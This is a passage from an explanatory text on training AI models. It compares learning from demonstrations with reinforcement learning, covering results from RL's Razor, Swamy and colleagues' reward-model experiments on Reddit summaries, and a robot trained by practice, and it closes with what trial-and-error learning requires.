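*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduced the loss of other abilities, but the model then performed worse on the task itself than one trained with reinforcement learning, even after more passes over the training data.

*RL's Razor* (2025) suggests why practice preserves more of a model's earlier behaviour than cloning does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 50% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 40%. If practice removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B the same, the model ends up using A five times out of six. If the demonstrator always uses B, cloning trains the model to use B every time. Both policies are then always correct, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy is 2.30 for the clone and only 0.51 for the practised model.

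In the experiments in *RL's Razor*, this distance predicted how much a model forgot, whichever way it had learned. Cloning did better than reinforcement learning when the demonstrations were chosen to keep the distance as small as possible. Practice has the advantage of finding nearby solutions without anyone having to choose them.

Together, the replies show that the collapse Chu and colleagues found depends on the demonstrations and the training schedule. Part of their claim still holds, because practice often produces suitable training examples by itself, while a person preparing demonstrations has to supply enough variety and match it to the model.

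### Why learning a reward first can help

It is puzzling that practice should help when the reward comes from a fixed set of data. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. They can then adjust the policy directly to make the preferred answers more probable, or fit a reward model to the preferences and let the policy practise against it. Fitting a reward model can't add information about what people want, since the model is based only on those comparisons.

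Swamy and colleagues make this precise. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward. Suppose also that the best policy chooses each answer with a probability proportional to exp(r), like the taxi drivers' routes with reward in place of negative cost. If A's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it 73% of the time, and the policy writes it about 2.7 times as often as B. The comparisons therefore determine the policy's relative probabilities directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

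In their experiments, the two methods gave different results. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm for both. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. This method clearly won with GPT-4o as the judge, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when they varied the amount of data.

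Their explanation is that recognising a good answer can be simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a program can recognise a good path by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to follow one from any starting point, it needs the right direction in every square. The simpler check may take fewer examples to learn, and practice then converts it into the more complicated policy. Ng and Russell made a similar argument for inferring rewards, as an earlier section described.

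This assumes that the reward is simpler than the best policy for it, and that training finds simple rewards from fewer examples even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. With unlimited data the advantage should disappear, because the examples would determine the right action everywhere.

Swamy and colleagues first tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for practice barely helped, so the lead did not seem to come just from having more examples. A reward model much smaller than the policy identified good summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

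They then removed the difference in difficulty in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. Practice now improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- They replaced the ordinary preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how closely the words of a summary match a particular human summary. A program that can calculate this score for every post must in effect contain all the human summaries, so it could just as well print them. Practice brought no improvement.

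These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but they cover only one kind of task. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement for other reasons. The test posts were similar to those used in training. The explanation accounts for why a policy can learn more from the same data, but that policy may still not cope with a changed goal or environment.

### A robot that practises

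Robots can also learn from their own attempts. *π∗0.6*, a 2025 paper from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model trained with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, and a person sometimes intervenes to correct it. The program estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and the policy receives this estimate as an extra input during further training. The policy can therefore learn from poor actions without imitating them.

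With this training, the robot folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, its hourly output more than doubled and its failure rate fell by about half. Practice can evidently improve speed as well as reliability, whereas cloning alone doesn't train a robot to work faster than its demonstrators. If the failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, for example, successes per hundred attempts rise only from 80 to 90, so most of a doubling in output would have to come from faster work.

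The robot made these gains on tasks it had practised. They are evidence that practice reduces compounding errors and speeds up slow work, but they don't show that a robot that has practised making espresso will adapt better to a new machine or a different drink. An earlier result gives some reason to doubt that it will. SimpleVLA-RL, which also used reinforcement learning, was nearly perfect on ordinary LIBERO tasks but usually failed in VLA-GAUGE.

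### What practice needs

Practice by trial and error requires a reward. Writing a program to check a sum is much easier than writing one to judge whether a drive was considerate to other road users. Developers can instead infer a reward from demonstrations or preferences, but it may fit those examples by relying on the wrong features.

The policy also needs to succeed occasionally. If it gets a problem right 1% of the time, all of its first eight attempts will fail in about 92% of cases, and it then learns nothing from a reward given only for correct answers. This is one reason developers usually begin with cloning. Yu and colleagues report evidence that a model from early in fine-tuning can be a better starting point for practice than a later one, even if the later model performs better before practice, because the model still has to try different things.

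Finally, the policy has to practise where its mistakes do little harm. A language model can write a thousand wrong answers, but a car can't safely learn to cross bridges by trial and error on real ones.

Even a successful policy may be wrong as soon as conditions change. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the practised Sokoban player's success rate fell from 90% to 10% on a larger grid with two boxes. Practice can even leave a program slightly worse off than the clone, as the five-road network shows. A program that practises with all the roads open until it always takes the cheapest route will go left at S every time. When the road from L to G closes, it still goes left, and each drive costs 9. The clone's drives cost 8.64 on average, because it sometimes goes right, as the driver did. The reward shaped the program's policy during training, but the finished policy doesn't use it to work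 out a new route.

More practice after the closure would correct this, but would involve some bad drives. It would be better to practise in a simulator that closes roads and changes destinations at random, with the closures and the destination as inputs to the policy. The program could then learn detours that no driver had demonstrated, which cloning alone does not guarantee. But the simulator would need a map of where every road leads, and a route planner with that map and the same reward could work out the detour without practising.
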